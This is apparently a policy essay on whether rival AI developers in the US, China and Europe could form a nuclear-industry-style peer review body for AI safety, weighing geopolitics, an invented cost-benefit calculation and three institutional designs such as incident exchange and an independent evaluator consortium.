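The Pax Silica declaration is not binding and does not mention safety reviews, so it doesn't stop an American developer from joining a body with Chinese members. But it will affect how officials think about such a body. The signatories say that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". WANO works on a similar principle, but its members watch for accidents in one another's plants, while the Pax Silica countries mainly watch for outsiders who might steal or disrupt something. By that standard, a company that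 explains its safety work to DeepSeek could look careless.

Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026). China has its own grouping, WAICO, which began in July with 29 members and soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, compares the two groupings to NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

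The editorial also gives good reasons to doubt its own comparison. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia agreed to an AI safety dialogue with China days after signing the declaration, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI with Chinese leaders. Even Bean, who supports the coalition, reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call it unfocused and non-binding.

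European governments are split. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but the United Kingdom was the only European country to sign in November. France, where Mistral is based, is not on The National's list of members and has put its effort into the Paris Call, which Chinese companies may join. European developers are therefore freer than American ones to deal with both sides, though they depend on American chips.

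President Trump's attitude may matter more than any declaration. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A voluntary private association could survive that objection because it wouldn't be global regulation. Trump also said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and that objection would be harder to overcome. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he put the American lead at a year or more.

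The US and Chinese governments do cooperate when the subject is narrow enough. In Shenzhen they agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said competition had nothing to do with that agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Before the summit, Bessent had also said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems. Such sharing would involve more technical detail than a review of office procedures.

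### Would developers join?

WANO's founders rarely shared a market, but AI developers compete for the same programmers, banks and governments in almost every country. A single engineer can take a useful training technique to a rival, which can have it in a product within months.

Accidents also affect AI developers differently from nuclear operators, because a developer can profit from a competitor's trouble, at least in the short run. After Chernobyl, every operator suffered and none gained customers in Ukraine. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, the American startup Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars, AI Central reported.

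This weakens the motive that held the nuclear industry together, but doesn't remove it. Anthropic said in June that applying the same government standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. An incident much worse than a jailbreak might well lead governments to impose such a halt. Developers can therefore gain from a competitor's small accident but would suffer from a very large one, and most accidents so far have been small.

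#### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how a developer might reason.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $2 billion, and peer review would cut that chance to 8%. The review is then worth 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. Preparing for it and lending staff to other companies' reviews cost $10 million, so on these figures alone the developer should join.

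Suppose that giving reviewers full access creates a 2% yearly risk of a leak that would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and the developer stays out of the review body. If reviewers see only procedures and the risk falls to 0.2%, the expected loss is $10 million a year and the developer joins.

| Average yearly effect on the developer | Full access | Procedures only |
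|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | +$40 million | +$40 million |
| Staff | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Risk of a leak | −$100 million | −$10 million |
| **Total** | **−$70 million** | **+$20 million** |

The developer breaks even when the risk of a leak is 0.6% a year, because 0.6% of $5 billion is $30 million, the benefit left after paying for staff. Nobody knows the real risk that precisely, so a cautious board could easily decide not to join.

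The second column also rests on a generous assumption, that reviewers who see less prevent just as many incidents. If a review of procedures prevented only half as many, it would be worth $20 million, and the developer would gain nothing by joining. So the body would need to protect secrets strictly while still letting reviewers see enough to prevent incidents, which leaves a fairly narrow range of designs.

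The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose the same incident would also do $8 billion of damage to people who could never recover it from the company. Cutting the chance by two percentage points would save them an average of $160 million a year. Even the full-access review would then be worth $90 million overall, but the developer would still refuse it because its own total is −$70 million. (Part of the leak's cost is also a competitor's gain, so the benefit to the world could be larger. If the competitor were careless with dangerous technology, it could be smaller.)

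Governments could make developers more willing to host reviews by making them pay for more of the harm they cause. Insurers could charge less for companies that host reviews, and large customers could refuse to buy from those that don't. American nuclear utilities already face similar pressure from their insurer, but AI developers mostly don't.

#### Who would say yes

The leading American companies would probably exchange incident reports, at least with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and both have let in independent evaluators they chose themselves. But neither is publicly known to have let a competitor's staff in to review its procedures. Either company seems very unlikely to invite a Chinese team in 2026, even if its lawyers approved. A leak would also do the most harm to the company with the best model, which may have the least to learn from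 the others.

Mistral and other European developers have more to gain, because they could see how larger companies organise their testing. They would also have to accept scrutiny, such as questions about why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

DeepSeek and Alibaba might value a favourable review if it reassured foreign customers. But they could not realistically join without Beijing's approval, and they would have to trust that American members weren't using reviews to find out which chips they had. The companies furthest behind would be the keenest to join, and the leaders would see little reason to help them catch up.

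### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful. Their team, led from Oxford, included researchers from France's CeSIA and from the United States and Canada. They note that rivals have often cooperated on dangerous technology when it suited both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

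The paper lists four risks of any joint work on AI safety. The work could make AI in general more dangerous, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply these questions to four areas of research:

- **Protocols**, such as safety frameworks and incident reporting standards, look fairly safe because they mostly write down what everyone already knows.
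- **Verification**, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, also looks fairly safe. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could build a hidden flaw into a shared checking tool.
- **Infrastructure**, such as shared computers and software, is riskier because a partner could use it to build more capable models.
- **Evaluations** are riskier when they concern sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks. The techniques that testers use to get the best performance from a model can also make it more useful.

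This supports the first step towards a peer review body, in which developers write common criteria and agree what counts as an incident. It supports site visits less strongly, because the paper covers research, not letting a rival's staff watch people work. Visitors who watch a company apply a protocol learn more than they would from reading it. The paper also doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk subject isn't necessarily useful.

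Companies and governments may also try to write standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples from telecommunications but regard them as exceptions and say the most important standards bodies still work well. American companies could also favour themselves by writing criteria that only a very rich developer can afford to meet.

### Three possible designs

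| | Incident exchange | Regional centres | Consortium with independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Written reports | Procedures, records and interviews | The models and their test results |
| Who checks | Nobody | Mixed teams using common criteria | Accredited evaluators |
| Main legal problem | Technical detail in a report | Export controls and Chinese secrecy rules | Foreign evaluators' access to models |
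| Main practical weakness | Companies may hide their worst incidents | Regions may drift apart | Too few qualified evaluators |

#### Incident exchange only

Members would send short reports of failures and near misses to a small neutral office, which would remove sensitive details and pass on the lessons. Each company's lawyers, and in China probably officials, could clear a report before it was sent. No foreigner would need a licence or permission to enter a company's site.

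Developers would first have to agree on what an "incident" is. Bucknall and colleagues say a shared definition could make different countries' reporting systems compatible, and that any standard must settle who receives which information and how serious an event has to be to qualify. They also note that public databases rely on news articles and so miss incidents the press never reported, which a private exchange could add.

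The exchange would cost little and could start with only a few members. But it would depend entirely on members' honesty, and a company under investigation or facing a lawsuit would have good reason to send nothing. WANO also had "silent" reactors, whose operators sent no reports, even though it had review teams as well.

#### Regional centres with mixed teams

The closest copy of WANO would have regional centres, perhaps in North America, Europe and Asia, all using the same written criteria. Most reviewers would come from the same region as the developer under review, which would keep the most sensitive conversations within one legal system. A few would come from elsewhere to check that the centres were equally strict.

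For example, a team of twelve reviewing Alibaba might include eight people from other Chinese companies and research institutes, two Europeans and two Singaporeans. The foreign members would read records and interview staff about incident response and release decisions, but would not enter the data centre. American engineers could help write the criteria without joining the visit.

European reviewers would be natural go-betweens, although the June order to Anthropic shut out French citizens as well as Chinese ones. Singapore is an obvious place for an Asian centre because it deals with both the US and China, but it isn't neutral because it signed the San Francisco Declaration. The November rule also requires licences for many advanced chips sent there.

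A regional structure would let Chinese and American developers belong to one body with little direct contact, much as WANO's structure allowed Ukraine's operator to leave the Moscow centre but stay in the association. But if Chinese companies reviewed only one another and American companies did the same, the two groups would soon interpret the common criteria differently. The few foreign members on each team would therefore be the most important part of the design, and also the part governments would be most likely to block.

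#### A consortium of developers and evaluators

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body quite different from WANO. Developers and independent evaluators would both be members, but the evaluators would do the testing. The consortium, rather than the developer, would decide who tested which model, to prevent a race to the bottom in which companies hire whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy.

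A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. If the model was likely to surpass existing systems, judged mainly by the computing power used, the best evaluators would test it repeatedly during training for dangerous new abilities. Less advanced models would still need rigorous tests, but evaluators could follow a more routine process. Each evaluator would then recommend approving or rejecting the model. If one evaluator found something dangerous, the consortium would warn the others and could coordinate a pause.

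To avoid conflicts of interest, the proposal suggests making developers passive members with no vote on standards and leaving decisions to evaluators who have no such conflicts. The paper also considers keeping evaluators anonymous so that they could reject a model without losing future work, but says this may be unrealistic in such a small field.

The consortium could catch a dangerous model that a review of procedures would miss. It would also avoid sending one developer's engineers into another's offices, which should appeal to companies worried about trade secrets. But it faces most of the other barriers. Evaluators would need access to the most advanced models before release, and an order like Lutnick's could cut off every foreign evaluator in a day. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the harder areas for rivals to share. The most serious competition law problems come from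 a coordinated pause and from the suggestion that the consortium could fix prices for evaluations, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise might need an exemption from American antitrust law.

They also hoped that a consortium independent of any one government could recruit experts from everywhere, without being limited by national security concerns. That was easier to imagine in 2023 than it is now. An office in Geneva or Singapore could hire anyone it liked, but an American developer would still need the US government's permission to show some of those people a controlled model.
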